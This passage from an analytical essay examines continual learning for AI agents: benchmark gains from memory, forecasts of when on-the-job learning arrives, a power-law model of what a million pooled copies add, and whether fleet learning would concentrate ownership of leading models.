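The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, achieved a gain of 25.4%, enough to raise a score of 40 out of 100 without experience to about 55. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead, and a purpose-built memory system gained only 8.6% and cost the most. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even when the feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Laboratories have released much stronger models since, so the scores have probably risen. But no leading laboratory appears to have offered a general model that keeps changing its weights as it learns a customer's work, and in August Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

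Amodei's more cautious statement could still be right. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects retraining to happen monthly, then weekly, then daily, with more and more data from real work and no single breakthrough at first. Cursor already retrains every five hours, but this improves one shared coding model and does not teach a copy about a particular workplace. In mid-2025 Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was 2032. They differ mainly because Kokotajlo expects automated research to speed up the search for better methods.

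### What the millionth copy would add

We assume here that copies can learn on the job and pool what they learn. If each copy works 250 shifts a year and a certain situation comes up once in 100,000 shifts, a fleet of 1,000 copies would meet it 2.5 times a year, and a fleet of a million would meet it 2,500 times.

Patel also suspects that returns would follow a power law in the number of copies, which sounds like a reason to doubt the value of the last 999,000. Both can be true. Suppose that a workplace has a few very common situations and an endless list of rarer ones, and that the situation in k-th place on the list comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−s). After n shifts of pooled experience, the chance that the next shift brings something the fleet has never met is roughly

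chance of something new ∝ n^(−(s − 1)/s)

A long tail of rare situations therefore produces a power law by itself. With s = 1.43, the exponent is 0.3. The table uses that value and assumes that 1,000 copies reduce the chance to 4% after a year.

| Copies | Meetings with the rare situation in a year | Time to collect 100 examples | Shifts that bring something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One every 400 years | 40,000 years | 32% |
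| 1,000 | 2.5 | 40 years | 4% |
| 100,000 | 250 | About 5 months | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | About 2 weeks | 0.5% |

A million copies see 1,000 times as many examples of any one rare situation as 1,000 copies do, but surprises become only eight times rarer. An employer might still pay a lot for that, since a copy that meets something new every 200 shifts instead of every 25 may no longer need a supervisor nearby. If the tail were heavier and the exponent were 0.1, the same increase in copies would only halve how often surprises occur.

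The advantage of the largest fleet also depends on how many examples the model needs. A fleet of 1,000 will in practice never learn the rare situation if the model needs 100 examples, but will learn it within five months on average if one is enough, as it often is for a person. Better learning methods would therefore reduce the value of having a million copies. Those methods would also have to include a way to tell success from failure, since the copies will learn little from 2,500 encounters if they don't notice that they handled the situation badly. Greenblatt thinks that current models are worse than people both at learning from few examples and at recognizing their own failures, though he sees no fundamental barrier to improvement.

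Some kinds of work offer few examples to learn from, however many copies are deployed. Kokotajlo points out that a company cannot send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same applies to running a central bank or merging two airlines. Sutskever doubts the value of more copies for another reason. He isn't sure how much literal copies of himself would add to his research, because a team needs people who think differently. Copies in different jobs might come to think differently, but pooling what they learn into one model every night would undo some of those differences.

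### Whether fleet learning would leave fewer owners

Several predictions that Patel published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in August 2026 point towards concentration. He expects the benefits of being ahead to grow faster once deployment becomes part of training. Eight months earlier he had expected no runaway winner, because he thought other laboratories would soon work out the first one's method and earlier feedback loops, such as user engagement with chatbots, had done little to reduce competition. The two views are compatible if rivals can copy a method of learning within months but cannot copy the experience gained in deployment.

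If errors fall with experience on a power law, that experience helps less than it seems to. With an exponent of 0.3, a company with ten times as much experience as its rival makes half as many errors, and the rival could cancel that lead with a better base model. The danger is greater for a newcomer, which starts with no experience, and in jobs where customers will accept only the most reliable model.

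Patel also expects laboratories to release their best models sooner. Under continual learning, Anthropic's four-month delay in releasing Mythos would have meant losing four months of lessons from customers. If a rival already had a year of such lessons and collected four more months during the delay, the rival's errors would fall by about 8%. That would put some pressure on Anthropic to release, but a company with serious doubts about safety could still wait. Anthropic's own staff were also using the model during those months, which gave it some experience, though only of one company's work.

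Learning on the job would make it harder for a customer to change providers. Patel compares the change to dismissing an employee who has spent months learning the business and hiring a stranger. How much harder it would be depends on where the lessons are stored. A company can take written notes to another provider's model, but a weight change only works with the model it was made for. If Lambert is right that notes and context are enough, fleet learning will do less to lock customers in. Even if the lessons are stored in weights, a firm that trained an open-weight model on its own work could keep both the lessons and the model.

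Patel's last argument is that a personal model could be expensive to run. To write each token, the chips have to fetch weights from memory, and one fetch can serve thousands of sessions if they all use the same weights. He calculates that a model like DeepSeek's V3 runs efficiently only with more than 2,400 sessions at once. A company whose 500 engineers each kept five agents busy would reach that number. An individual with a personal set of weights might pay over 100 times as much per token.

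This holds only if personal learning requires changing all the weights, as Patel himself says. Many users' LoRA corrections can share one base model and one fetch of its weights. In September 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines reported that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning even with very small corrections, but fell behind when there was more training data than the correction could hold. A correction could probably hold one person's lessons for a long time. A large company's lessons might not fit, but the company can afford its own weights. The cost argument is therefore weaker, and it concerns which customers get a personal model, not how many companies own the base models.

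Sutskever thinks competition would survive through specialisation. One company might use years of computing and experience to become excellent at litigation, and others would choose a different field instead of repeating the work. Patel objected that whoever built the learner first could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his intuition was strongly against it.

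Which of them is right may depend on whether customers let providers pool what their AI learns. A law firm has little reason to let its sessions improve a rival firm's AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business data from training by default. If that continues, providers will be unable to combine what their copies learn at different firms, and several providers could survive, each with customers who find it expensive to leave. Patel expects laboratories to offer discounts to firms that share their sessions and to withhold the best models from those that refuse. If enough firms accept, the provider with the most customers will have a pooled model that no rival can train from public data. Fewer companies would then probably own the leading models than under central training now, because a rival can buy chips and copy methods but would have to win over customers one at a time.
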